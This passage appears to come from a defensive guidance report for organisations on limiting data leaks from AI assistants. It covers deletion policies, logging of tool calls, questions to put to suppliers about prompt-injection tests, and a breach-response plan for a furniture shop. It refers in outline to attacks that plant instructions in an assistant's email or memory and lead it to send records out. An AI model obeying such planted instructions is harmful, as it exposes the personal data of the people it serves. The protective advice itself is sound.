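Deleting saved data sooner limits how much an attacker can steal at once. If an assistant saves five details a day and deletes each after 30 days, it holds at most 150. If it keeps everything, it will hold 3,650 after two years. Deletion can also remove instructions that an attacker has planted in memory, as in the CoSnitch attack.

A retention policy is useful only if deletion works, and deletion did not fully work in any of the assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested. An organisation can test this itself by giving the assistant an invented fact, deleting that fact, and later asking about it in different ways.

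### Record what the assistant did

Investigating a leak requires more than a log of conversations, because in the tests by Lan and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, the agent's answer often gave no sign of what the agent had sent or opened. A useful log also shows each tool call, the records the call returned, where any data was sent, and which outside material was in the context.

Some of this information may exist only on the supplier's systems, as when the ReLeak attacks sent data out through Microsoft's servers. The contract should therefore specify which logs the supplier keeps, for how long, and how quickly the customer can obtain them.

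Logs can also leak data. The Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had copied links from some customers' requests, including requests marked for zero retention, and had opened some of those links. It has since deleted the links from its logs and disabled the mechanism on the routes it had identified. An organisation can reduce this risk by logging record numbers instead of the records, restricting who can read the logs, and deleting them on schedule.

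### Ask suppliers for evidence

A supplier's statement that its assistant resists prompt injection means little without details of the test. A buyer can ask for:

- the success rate for attacks that disclose data, separately from other harms
- the number of attempts and scenarios behind each rate
- results for the product as sold, with the same model, tools and safeguards
- results against an attacker who could practise on the product
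- the time taken to fix earlier flaws, and how the supplier checked for exploitation

One low figure doesn't rule out a serious weakness, as Anthropic's widely varying results for Opus 5 show. Buyers should also ask whether an assistant discloses personal or sensitive data without prompt injection. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) describes two relevant sets of tests. PrivacyPeek checks whether agents collect sensitive information outside their task, and ToolPrivacyBench checks whether private information goes only to authorised tools.

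Small organisations may not get these answers. Buyers may lack the bargaining power or technical visibility to check what happens further up the supply chain, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank. They can still buy directly from a supplier rather than through a chain of resellers, and check default settings. OpenRouter, for example, allows providers that may store data unless the customer changes the default.

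Organisations can also plant fake credentials in the prompts they send, as Dragos recommends, and treat any use of them as an incident. For the most sensitive work, they can run a model on their own computers. This avoids sending data to an outside model provider but does not prevent prompt injection, since a local model can still follow an attacker's instructions and send data out through a connected tool.

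### Prepare for a leak

The 72-hour period leaves little time to work out who can disconnect the assistant or obtain its logs. A plan for the furniture shop might have these steps:

1. Disconnect the assistant's tools and stop it from reading new email, while preserving its logs.
2. Find the hostile message and search other mailboxes for copies, including unread ones.
3. Inspect and clear the assistant's memory, since changing a password will not remove planted instructions.
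4. Revoke passwords and access keys that were in reach, and check whether anyone has used them.
5. Establish which records the assistant retrieved and where it sent them.
6. Notify the regulator and the affected people as required, adding details as they emerge.

Someone also needs authority to make these decisions at weekends. A separate procedure should cover newly announced flaws with no known victims. The shop would check whether it uses the affected product, search its records for signs of an attack, and write down what it found. It would notify the regulator only if there was a reportable breach.

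### Would strict limits make assistants useless?

People use assistants partly to avoid deciding in advance what information a task will need. Someone who asks "what do I need to do before Friday?" may want the assistant to look through email, a calendar, bank messages and a child's school notices. If it has to request access to each one, the user may find it easier to do the job by hand, or may approve every request without reading it.

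For many workplace tasks, software can limit an assistant's access to what the task requires. When a customer logs in and asks about a delivery, the software can give the assistant access to only that customer's orders, which is all it needs to answer, and remove that access when the conversation ends. If an employee asks the assistant to compare complaints from all customers, the software can remove names and addresses from the complaints and withhold any tool for sending email.

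PrivacyBench gives some evidence that better privacy rules need not make an assistant less helpful. With privacy instructions, the assistants on average leaked fewer secrets and also withheld fewer from people who were allowed to know them, although GPT-5 Nano withheld more. The tool filter on the banking agent also had mixed effects on usefulness.

The objection is strongest for a general personal assistant, whose tasks are hard to predict. Even this kind of assistant can search widely while it has no way to send anything out, then work with a smaller set of data when it needs to contact someone. This takes more effort to design, and some requests will still need both broad access and an outgoing channel at once. An organisation that allows this combination for personal data should record why the task requires it and who accepted the risk, because Article 5 makes the controller responsible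 for showing that the access was necessary.
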